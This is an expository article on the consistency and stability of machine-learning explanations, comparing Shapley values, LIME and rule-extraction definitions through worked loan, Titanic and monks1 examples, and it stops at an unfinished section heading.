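# Consistency and Stability of Explanations: Comparing Reasons Across Models and Across Similar Instances

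## What is an explanation of a prediction, and how are two of them compared?

A machine-learning model is a procedure, built from past data, that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. An explanation of a prediction is an account of what in the description led the model to it. People want explanations because many of the most accurate models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to understand by reading them. *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) lists properties for judging explanations, two of which require comparing one explanation with another. Consistency is the similarity of explanations from different models trained on the same task. Stability is the similarity of one model's explanations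 for similar cases. Measuring either property requires a method for producing explanations and a way to measure how much two of them differ.

### One prediction or the whole model

An instance is one case that a model receives, such as one patient, applicant or image. Its features are the separate facts that describe it, such as income, age or the brightness of a pixel. A model that sorts instances into classes returns a label ("approve" or "refuse"), usually based on a score such as a probability of repayment. Two models can give an applicant the same label with scores of 0.51 and 0.99, so agreement on labels is weaker than agreement on scores. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered the score.

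Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec illustrate this with passengers on the Titanic. They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict survival from travelling class, sex, and whether the passenger was an adult or a child. The model gave one woman in second class a 0.86 probability of survival. The attribution assigns positive contributions to her sex and class and a tiny negative one to her being an adult. She died, but this does not make the explanation wrong, because it accounts for the model's output and not for what happened to her. Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, and an explanation can have high fidelity even when the prediction is wrong.

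The passenger's attribution is a local explanation because it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, often by averaging local ones over many instances. On average in the Titanic forest, being female, being a child or travelling first class counted strongly towards survival, while third class counted mostly against it. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec averaged positive and negative contributions separately, because a feature value that raises the predicted chance of survival for some passengers and lowers it for others could otherwise average out to nearly zero and look irrelevant. A global ranking is a poor guide to individual predictions, since a feature can matter a great deal in one prediction and hardly at all on average, or the reverse.

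### Shapley values

Many attribution methods work by hiding a feature and measuring how the score changes. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so these methods replace the feature's value with values from other instances and average the resulting scores. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example with apartment prices. A model predicts a price of €310,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment that is near a park and does not allow cats. When the cat rule is replaced with that of a randomly chosen apartment, the prediction rises to €320,000. The ban therefore contributes −€10,000 on that draw, and averaging over more draws gives a better estimate of its contribution.

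Robnik-Šikonja (2018) points out in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* that hiding features one at a time fails when one feature can stand in for another. For example, a lender's model might give a score of 1 to anyone with a steady job or a guarantor, and 0 to everyone else. If an applicant has both, hiding either one leaves the score at 1. Each feature therefore appears to contribute nothing, though together they are the whole reason for the score.

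Shapley values avoid this by hiding features in every possible combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier uses of the idea in machine learning and named the resulting family of methods SHAP. The procedure starts with all features hidden, reveals them one by one, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

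Suppose half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently. Three quarters then have at least one, so the expected score before anything is known is 0.75. Revealing the applicant's job first raises the expected score to 1, a contribution of 0.25, and the guarantor then adds nothing. If the guarantor is revealed first, it contributes the 0.25 and the job adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature contributes 0.125. The two values sum to 0.25, the difference between the expected score and the applicant's actual score.

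In general, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features that does not include $i$. $v(S)$ is the expected score when the features in $S$ have the instance's own values and the rest are hidden. The bracket is therefore the change in expected score from revealing $i$ once $S$ is known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

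Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions sum correctly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They call the third condition "consistency", which is confusing because Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use that word for a different property.

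The proof does not specify where the filled-in values come from. They can come from the data at large, or only from instances that resemble this one in the features already revealed. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but, to make the calculation practical, assume that features are independent, which reduces it to the first. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background data, the pool from which the filled-in values are drawn, as part of the definition of a Shapley value. Two analysts with different pools can both calculate correctly and get different Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

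The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation must consider $2^{d-1}$ groups for each of $d$ features, which is more than half a million groups per feature when there are 20. Some models allow a shortcut. In a linear model with independent features, for example, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. For models in general, programs estimate the sum from a random sample of groups or orders and a limited set of background instances.

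### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), starts from the thought that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one instance. The steps are these:

1. Describe the instance as a list of parts that are present: the words of a text, or patches of an image.
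2. Create many variations by switching off random selections of the parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every variation and record the score.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that near variations count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only a few parts, and read the attribution from its coefficients.

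The fit in the last step minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ the simple one, $z$ a variation and $\pi_x(z)$ its weight. A cap on the number of parts keeps $g$ short enough to read.

The lender's model shows how LIME's result relates to a Shapley value. With two features there are only four variations, so random sampling is unnecessary. If each feature switched off halves a variation's weight, the best linear fit gives the job and the guarantor a coefficient of one third each. If all four variations have equal weight, the coefficients are one half. The Shapley values were 0.125. The two features are equally important in all three results, but the numbers are on different scales, partly because "off" in LIME means having no job, whereas "hidden" in SHAP means that nobody knows whether there is one. The two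 methods are still closely related, since Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values with one particular choice of weights. They named that version Kernel SHAP.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave an example of how such attributions can reveal a flaw that accuracy alone does not. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

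For images, a common alternative is to calculate the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. A map of the gradient's size at every pixel shows which regions the prediction is most sensitive to.

### Four reasons why two explanations may differ

Two attributions can differ for four reasons. If the model changed while the instance and the method stayed the same, the difference concerns consistency. If the instance changed slightly and the model stayed the same, it concerns stability. If only the method changed, say from SHAP to LIME, the difference is an example of what Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Attributions can also differ when nothing was changed, because many methods draw random samples, and this is called run-to-run variation.

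Explanations can vary greatly from run to run. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same neural network's confident refusal of the same loan application, and the two runs had none of their top three features in common. In one run, those features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history.

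Sampling noise can distort measurements of both properties. Someone who compares two models with a sampling method may report the noise as inconsistency. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) guarded against this by first checking how many samples the methods needed. Before comparing neural networks, they explained each instance ten times per network, and they settled on 300 samples for both LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their software's defaults, 50 for LIME and 25 for Kernel SHAP, were too few for many of their networks.

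### Measuring the distance between two attributions

Suppose two attributions for the same loan applicant read (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15).

| Feature | First attribution | Rank | Second attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Existing debt | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Savings | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Loan size | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
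| Age of oldest account | 0.05 | 5 | 0.15 | 3 |

Whether two explanations count as similar can depend on how many reasons are compared. Suppose one explanation ranks income first and debt second, and the other ranks debt first and income second. An applicant who asks for the main reason gets contradictory answers, but one who asks for the two main reasons gets the same pair from both.

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between explanations from different methods. Twenty-one named a different set of top features, 19 a different direction of contribution, and 18 a different order among the top features. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable, for the reason the lender's model illustrates. But when the method stays fixed and only the model or the instance changes, the values are at least of the same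 kind, so there is less reason to ignore them.

The usual measure for sets of top features is intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top two features it is 1, because both sets contain income and debt. The top three are income, debt and savings in one attribution, and debt, income and account age in the other. Two features appear in both sets and four in either, so the value is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues divide by the size of the list instead, which gives two thirds, so a figure for "top-three overlap" can mean either measure. Neither measure reflects the order of features within the list. They also ignore direction, because the lists normally rank features by absolute size. If the second attribution had given debt −0.40, the overlap would be the same, although debt would count against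 the prediction. Krishna and colleagues added a separate measure, sign agreement, to detect such differences.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and without ties the formula is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2. Their squares sum to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Kendall's tau works on the same rankings but counts pairs. Of the ten possible pairs of features, six have the same order in both attributions and four do not, which gives (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

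*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that both rank measures give every position equal weight. With five features, swapping the top two lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two. But the first swap matters far more to someone who has just learned why a bank refused them a loan.

Pearson's correlation uses the contributions themselves. Both attributions have a mean of 0.20. The products of the paired deviations from that mean add up to 0.065. Dividing this by 0.085, the sum of squared deviations in each attribution, gives about 0.76. This is well above Spearman's 0.5 because income and debt have the largest contributions in both attributions and dominate the sum, while the reordering of the small contributions reduces it only slightly.

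| Measure | Value for the pair |
|---|---|
| Same top feature | no |
| Intersection over union, top two | 1 |
| Intersection over union, top three | 0.5 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.76 |

Real explanations show the same spread. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn, "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and compared LIME's attributions before and after. The similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The lowest figure comes from a strict variant of Kendall's measure that, as they define it, counts the positions at which the two lists differ. The highest comes from a version of intersection over union that gives important words more weight. Part of the apparent change is an artefact of working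 with text, since "vomit" and "puked" count as different features although they mean the same thing.

Measures based on size can barely register changes that a reader would notice at once. Hwang and colleagues used simulated random attributions to set a threshold of notable disagreement for each measure, then compared repeated SHAP runs on a set of credit records. The share of comparisons over the threshold rounded to zero when measured by straight-line distance between the attributions, but was 49% for one of the neural networks when measured by overlap of the top three features. Both results are possible because a tiny shift in the numbers can reorder features whose contributions are nearly equal. Müller and colleagues also found that distance and top-feature measures seldom gave similar results for how much their networks differed. Which of the two showed more difference depended on the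 data and the explanation method.

The choice of measure matters even more when a cut-off is applied. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, chose Spearman's correlation because practitioners and regulators work with rankings, and counted a disagreement as substantial when the value fell below 0.5. The loan applicant's two attributions have a Spearman's correlation of exactly 0.5, so they would not count as a substantial disagreement. Their Kendall's tau is well below 0.5 and their Pearson's correlation is well above it, so the same cut-off would count them as a substantial disagreement under Kendall's tau but not under Pearson's correlation.

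## What do consistency and stability mean?

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec defined consistency and stability without choosing any of these measures. Their definitions take up a few lines in a list of thirteen properties, in a chapter mostly about computing explanations and how a software company used them to forecast sales. Other researchers have used both words differently, before 2018 and since, so a reader who sees a method called "consistent" has to find out which meaning the writer intends.

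### The list of thirteen properties

Four of the properties describe an explanation method in general. Expressive power is the form its explanations take, such as if-then rules, decision trees or linear models. Translucency is how much the method uses the model's internal workings instead of treating it as a black box. Portability is the range of models it works with, and algorithmic complexity is how much computation it needs.

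The other nine concern the quality of the explanations. They are fidelity, consistency, stability and these six:

- Accuracy: how well an explanation of one decision carries over to new instances.
- Comprehensibility: how readable it is, and how long.
- Certainty: whether it reflects how sure the model is of its prediction.
- Degree of importance: whether it shows how much each feature or rule matters.
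- Novelty: whether it reveals that an instance is unlike the training data.
- Representativeness: how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

Consistency across models is easier to test with a portable method, one that works on many types of model. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, so the same procedure can explain a random forest and a neural network. A method that relies on gradients cannot be applied directly to a decision tree, because the tree's output changes in jumps. Someone who used gradients to explain a network would need another method for the tree, and could not tell whether a difference between the explanations came from the models or the methods.

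### The two definitions in full

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec define consistency as the extent to which "similar explanations are generated from different models trained on the same task". Stability is the extent to which "similar explanations are generated for similar instances" by the same model. They add nearly the same comment to both definitions, that explanations may vary even when predictions are alike because of "the variance of certain explanation methods".

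They give no formula. If $E(f,x)$ is the explanation of model $f$'s prediction for instance $x$, and $s$ is a measure of similarity such as Spearman's correlation, the plainest reading is

$$\text{consistency: } s\bigl(E(f,x),\,E(g,x)\bigr),\qquad \text{stability: } s\bigl(E(f,x),\,E(f,x')\bigr),$$

where $g$ is another model trained on the same task and $x'$ is an instance close to $x$. Averaging over many instances turns each expression into a score. Anyone who wants to calculate one must still choose $s$ and decide how close $x'$ has to be.

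Even this reading adds the requirement that both models explain the same instance, which is not in the definition of consistency. The comment attached to the definition refers to explanations of similar instances, which is the subject of stability. The comment also refers to similar predictions, but the definition does not require them. If two models make opposite predictions about an applicant, their different reasons could therefore lower the consistency score.

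Stability also has a narrower scope than consistency, because it applies only to local explanations. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a global explanation does not depend on any particular instance, so it cannot change between instances. Consistency applies to both kinds, since global explanations of two models can be compared as easily as local ones.

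It can be unclear whether two models perform "the same task". The software company had records of 448 sales opportunities, each described by 22 attributes, and trained models to predict whether a deal would be won. To find out why it was gaining so few new clients, the sales team trained a separate model on the 158 deals that involved them. In that model, forming a partnership with another company was the strongest reason for expecting success, while up-selling had little or no effect, as only existing clients can be up-sold. A model of all the deals and a model of new-client deals both predict the outcome of a deal, so they arguably share a task, but the team wanted the second model because winning new clients might depend on different factors.

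"Variance" is ambiguous too. It could mean variation between runs, which shrinks when the method draws more samples, or it could mean that the method is too sensitive to small differences between instances, which more sampling would not fix.

The larger omission is that the models may rely on different features. Suppose one lender's model relies on income and another's on savings. A method with no sampling noise and perfect fidelity will correctly explain them differently. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec mention only the method as a cause of differing explanations, which makes low consistency look like a defect of the method. Elsewhere in the chapter, they write that explanations depend on the model, and they recommend general methods partly because these let users compare different types of model. Such comparisons would have little point if every model were supposed to get the same explanation,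 so the omission looks like a result of brevity more than a considered view.

### Origins in rule extraction

The chapter traces its list to research on extracting rules from neural networks, particularly *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) and a 2005 survey by Henrik Jacobsson. Rule extraction turns a trained network into statements such as "if income is above €30,000 and no payments are overdue, approve". Researchers can do this by having the network label many examples and then training a rule-learning program on those labels.

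Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, lists the five criteria of the 1995 survey: expressive power, translucency, portability, algorithmic complexity and rule quality, which divides into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Eight of the thirteen names in the 2018 list therefore come from that survey, but stability does not. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec credit the rest to two later papers, including the one that introduced LIME, and to their own work, without specifying which came from where.

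The early definition of consistency compared how rules classified examples, not the rules themselves. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes the 1995 criterion, under which rules are consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. Bologna and Hayashi still used this definition in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* (2018), published the same year as Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's chapter. Jacobsson's definition is closer to Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's, since he defines consistency as the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield "equivalent rules".

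Two rules can be consistent under one of these definitions and inconsistent under another. Suppose one network's rule is "approve anyone with an income above €30,000" and another's is "approve anyone with savings above €5,000". If everyone in the test data who meets either condition also meets the other, the two rules classify all of them the same way. The rules are then perfectly consistent by the definition Zhou reports, although they have no reason in common. Comparing the wording of rules has the reverse problem, because "approve anyone with a job or a guarantor" and "refuse anyone with neither" look different but are the same rule.

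The problem is smaller in Jacobsson's own field. He studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, and the rules extracted from them are finite state machines. Such a machine changes state as it reads the symbols and, in the simplest case, accepts or rejects the whole sequence at the end. Two machines are equivalent if they accept exactly the same sequences. Any deterministic machine can be reduced to a smallest equivalent one, which is unique apart from the names of its states, so equivalent machines reduce to the same machine. Most of the extraction methods Jacobsson reviewed include this reduction. Two sets of if-then rules, however, can agree on a limited set of test applicants and still be different.

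Judging consistency by classifications also ties it closely to fidelity. Zhou measures the fidelity of a rule set as the share of test examples on which it agrees with its network. Suppose two networks disagree on a share $\delta$ of the examples, and their rule sets depart from them on shares $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The rule sets can disagree only where the networks disagree or where at least one rule set departs from its network, so

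$$\text{disagreement between rule sets}\;\le\;\delta+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

If the networks agree on 97% of examples and each rule set has 95% fidelity, the rule sets must agree on at least 87%. With perfect fidelity, the rule sets disagree exactly where the networks do, so their consistency equals the agreement between the networks' predictions, which can be measured without extracting rules.

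This definition could not be applied to attributions either because, as Subhash and colleagues note, a list of feature contributions does not by itself provide a way to predict an output. A set of properties meant to cover LIME and Shapley values therefore needed a definition that compares the explanations directly.

Andrews, Tickle and Diederich give a third definition in a later book chapter on rule extraction, written with medical uses in mind. They call an extraction algorithm consistent if it produces the same rule set in different runs on the same trained network and test set. Here the rules themselves are compared, but only across runs, because the network no longer varies. If Zhou's account of their 1995 survey is right, they used the word for two quite different comparisons.

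Whatever the definition, hardly anyone had measured consistency by 2006. Jacobsson found only indirect results. In one, from 1992, C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted machines from a network at successive stages of its training, and the machines from the later stages were all equivalent. Jacobsson treats the network at these stages as a set of similar networks. In other work, researchers kept the network fixed and varied how finely the extraction method divided its internal states. Dividing the range of each of $N$ internal units into $q$ intervals gives $q^N$ cells, each of which can become a state of the machine. Christian Omlin, Giles and Clifford Miller took equivalence between the machines for increasing values of $q$ as a sign that the network would handle new sequences well.

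In that work, similarity between explanations was evidence about the network, not a sign of a good method. Jacobsson suggested going further by using extracted rules to measure how much two networks differ, because networks with completely different weights can behave the same way. For that purpose, a large difference between the rules would be a finding that the method should reveal.

### Molnar's version

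*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, another chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, restates the thirteen properties and makes important changes to consistency and stability. For consistency, Molnar asks how much explanations differ between models that were trained on the same task and produce similar predictions. In his example, one method explains a support vector machine and a linear regression model whose predictions are very close. If the explanations are very similar, they are highly consistent.

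The added condition can change a score considerably. Suppose two credit models, A and B, rate four applicants, and someone uses Spearman's correlation to measure how similar their explanations are.

| Applicant | Score from A | Score from B | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.1 |

The average similarity over all four applicants is 0.4. Without applicant 3, on whom the models disagree sharply, it is 0.6. The second average still includes applicant 4, for whom the models give nearly the same score but different explanations. Molnar does not specify how close predictions must be, or whether the condition applies to each instance or to the models as a whole. If it applies to the models as a whole, A and B might be too different to compare.

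Molnar adds a caveat that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec left out. He calls consistency "somewhat tricky" because two models can reach similar predictions from different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Their explanations then have to differ, so high consistency is desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships.

This is a clear improvement, but it makes a consistency score hard to interpret on its own. One can't tell whether a low score is a problem without already knowing whether the models make their predictions for the same reasons, which is usually what the explanations were supposed to reveal. Real data rarely help because, as Molnar writes in the same chapter, they contain no ground truth for explanations. Simulated data can provide something close to it.

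Molnar's definition of stability adds an exception: slight changes to an instance should not substantially change its explanation unless they also strongly change the prediction. In one case, the sales team corrected one attribute of an open deal, recording that there were no competitors, and considered assigning a seller with more expertise in the product. With these two changes and the other 20 attributes the same, the model's estimate of the chance of winning rose from 0.52 to 0.68. If the two versions of the deal count as similar, any change in the explanation lowers stability under the 2018 definition. Under Molnar's definition, it does not lower stability if a rise of 0.16 is a strong change in the prediction, but he sets no threshold.

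He also distinguishes two meanings of "variance". An explanation method may react strongly to slight changes in the features, or it may contain a random step, such as LIME's sampling. Explaining an unchanged instance twice can reveal the random step, but it doesn't test how the method responds to changes in the features.

Molnar considers consistency good only under a condition, but writes that "High stability is always desirable." He accepts that two models can make similar predictions for different reasons, but not that one model can do so for two similar instances.

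### Other meanings of the same words

To organize such definitions, Subhash and colleagues began with five years of papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. They found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. They call stability "robustness" or "sensitivity", and note that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. They think stability matters because people assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar-looking inputs, and may act wrongly if it does not.

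They sort almost all the properties they found into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups). None of these categories covers comparing explanations from different models, so consistency in the 2018 sense doesn't clearly fit any of them.

They also discuss an earlier set of twelve properties, which Meike Nauta and colleagues drew from a survey of about 300 papers in 2022. In this set, Co-12, "consistency" means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and stability is called "continuity". Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, uses "explanation consistency" for a framework of three axioms. Identity requires identical instances to have identical explanations, separability requires different instances to have different ones, and stability requires similar instances to have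 similar ones. Without separability, a method could satisfy the framework by giving every instance the same explanation. Honegger used the axioms to compare LIME and SHAP on predictions of house prices and machine failures.

| Term | Used by | What it compares | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Jacobsson | Rules from different networks trained on the same task | Consistency |
| Consistency | Zhou; Bologna and Hayashi | Classifications by rules from different training sessions | Agreement between predictions |
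| Consistency | Andrews, Tickle and Diederich | Rules from repeated runs on one network | Run-to-run variation |
| Consistency | Nauta and colleagues | Explanations of identical inputs | Run-to-run variation |
| Consistency | Lundberg and Lee | A feature's value in two models, one of which gives the feature a larger effect | None |
| Explanation consistency | Honegger | Explanations of identical, different and similar instances | Stability, in part |
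| Continuity | Nauta and colleagues | Explanations of similar inputs | Stability |
| Robustness, sensitivity | Subhash and colleagues | Explanations before and after a small change to the input | Stability |

Lundberg and Lee's use is the easiest to confuse with the 2018 property, because it also involves two models. The lender's model that accepts either a job or a guarantor shows how much the two ideas differ. For an applicant with both, each feature had a Shapley value of 0.125. Suppose a second lender's model uses only the job. It also gives this applicant a score of 1, but the Shapley values are 0.5 for the job and 0 for the guarantor. The job matters more in the second model and its value is higher, as Lundberg and Lee require, but the two models' explanations differ widely even though they give the applicant the same score.

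## How can two models make the same predictions for different reasons?

The two lenders' models agree about an applicant with both a job and a guarantor but disagree about one with only a guarantor, so their predictions are the same only in a weak sense. "The same predictions" can mean at least five things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What is equal | What may still differ |
|---|---|
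| Accuracy | Which instances each model gets wrong |
| The label of one instance | That instance's score, and the labels of other instances |
| The labels of all the data at hand | The scores, and the labels of new instances |
| The scores of all the data at hand | The output for combinations of feature values that the data lack |
| The output for every possible input | The steps of the calculation |

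The first two are independent, because a good model and a bad model can agree about one applicant. Each of the last three implies all those above it, provided the one instance is in the data.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants. Suppose each labels 90% of applicants correctly. They agree about everyone if they make mistakes on the same applicants, but disagree about 20% of applicants if their mistakes don't overlap. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the term predictive multiplicity for such disagreement between models that perform about equally well. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same instance seem equally plausible. Different reasons are unsurprising when one model approves an applicant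 and another refuses, but the cases where the models agree are harder.

### The same label for one instance

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko give an example in another chapter of the 2018 book that contains Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list. The example uses monks1, an artificial data set in which an instance belongs to class 1 if its first feature equals its second or if its fifth feature is 1. They explained two models' predictions for an instance that meets both conditions. A neural network had learned both conditions. A naive Bayes classifier weighs the evidence from each feature separately, so it cannot represent a match between two features, but it still predicted class 1 correctly because the fifth feature was 1.

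The Shapley values are easy to calculate by hand for idealised versions of the two models. The three relevant features are $a_1$ and $a_2$, which take three values each, and $a_5$, which takes four. We assume all combinations are equally likely. One model applies the full rule, and the other outputs 1 when $a_5=1$ and 0 otherwise.

Before any feature is known, the expected output of the full rule is

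$$\tfrac13+\tfrac14-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac12.$$

Revealing $a_1$ alone leaves this at 1/2, because $a_2$ still has a one-in-three chance of matching it. The output becomes certain once $a_5$ is known or both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are known, and the feature that makes it certain gets the remaining 1/2. In four of the six possible orders that feature is $a_5$, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. It is $a_1$ in one order and $a_2$ in another, so each of them has a Shapley value of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

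The second model has an expected output of 1/4, and $a_5$ accounts for the entire rise to 1.

| Model and method | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule, Shapley values | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Only $a_5$, Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Full rule, hiding one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a_5$, hiding one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

Both models predict class 1, and Shapley values rank $a_5$ first for both, but only the full rule takes the match between $a_1$ and $a_2$ into account. If $a_5$ changes to 2, the full rule still gives class 1, while the other model switches to class 0. The two models disagree on 9 of the 36 combinations, so the other model is only 75% accurate, which can't be inferred from its prediction for this instance.

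Part of the gap between 1/3 and 3/4 comes from the models' different average outputs, not from different reasoning. Each model's contributions must add up to its output minus its average output, and that average is 1/2 for the full rule and 1/4 for the other model. If a naive Bayes classifier trained on every combination output probabilities instead of labels, it would give 1 when $a_5=1$ and 1/3 otherwise. Its average output would then be 1/2, the same as the full rule's, and its Shapley values for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_5$ would be 0, 0 and 1/2. The values for $a_1$ and $a_2$ would still be zero, but the apparent gap in the importance of $a_5$ would shrink from 5/12 to 1/6.

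Hiding one feature at a time gives every feature in the full rule a score of zero, for the same reason that it failed with the job and the guarantor. Someone relying on this method would conclude that no feature contributed to the better model's prediction, and would report an inconsistency that the method partly caused.

### The same labels for all the data

Agreement on every label is a much stronger condition, but it still allows the main reason to be different. Suppose two lenders approve anyone with a score of at least 0.5, and their models calculate

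$$A=0.45\,j+0.15\,g,\qquad B=0.15\,j+0.45\,g,$$

where $j$ is 1 for an applicant with a job and $g$ is 1 for an applicant with a guarantor. Both lenders approve applicants who have both and refuse everyone else, so their labels agree for every possible applicant. Approved applicants even get the same score, 0.60, from both models. But if half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently, the Shapley values for an approved applicant are 0.225 for the job and 0.075 for the guarantor in model A, and the other way round in model B.

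The disagreement comes entirely from applicants whom both lenders refuse. Someone with only a job scores 0.45 in A and 0.15 in B. The difference disappears if we explain the label instead of the score, because both models label applicants with a job and a guarantor 1 and everyone else 0. Each feature then gets a Shapley value of 3/8 in both models.

So a consistency score depends on which output the explanations are about, as well as on the measure of similarity. A difference between the models' scores may not matter to an applicant who learns only the decision, but it matters to a lender that sets interest rates by score or plans to lower its cut-off to 0.4. At that cut-off, A would start approving people with only a job, and B people with only a guarantor.

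### The same scores for all the data

Two models can also give identical scores to every instance in the data while using different features. The simplest case is when one feature duplicates another. Suppose a lender records whether an applicant's declared income passes a threshold ($x_1$) and whether the income on their payslips does ($x_2$). The two match in every past record, and half of applicants pass. If one model outputs $x_1$ and the other outputs $x_2$, no test on the lender's records can tell the models apart.

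Whether the two models' explanations differ depends on how the method fills in values for a hidden feature. Shapley values are called marginal, or interventional, if the method draws those values from the whole dataset, and conditional, or observational, if it infers them from the features already revealed. The two kinds generally agree only when features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and duplicate features are completely dependent.

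For an applicant who passes on both, the instance is (1, 1). The model that outputs $x_1$ has an expected output of 1/2 before anything is known, and revealing $x_1$ first raises it to 1 under either approach. The approaches differ when $x_2$ is revealed first. If the method fills in $x_1$ from the data at large, the expected output stays at 1/2, so $x_2$ contributes nothing in either order. If the method infers $x_1$ from $x_2$, the expected output rises to 1 at once, and $x_2$ gets the whole 1/2 in that order. Averaged over both orders, each feature then gets 1/4.

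| Way of hiding features | Model that outputs $x_1$ | Model that outputs $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Conditional | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The marginal values attribute the two models' predictions to completely different features, while the conditional values are identical for both models. The conditional values therefore don't show the only difference between the models, even though they look perfectly consistent.

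This holds in general. A conditional Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that actually occur, so any two models that agree on all of those combinations have the same conditional values, even if they differ on others. A study that measured consistency this way would always find that models with the same scores have the same reasons, because the definition guarantees it.

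When the duplicates are imperfect, the conditional values differ slightly between the two models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a version in which $x_2$ equals $x_1$ only with some probability. If that probability is 0.9, the conditional values for (1, 1) are 0.3 and 0.2 for the model that outputs $x_1$, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the other. The marginal values stay at 1/2 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 1/2 for the second.

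### Which way of hiding features is better?

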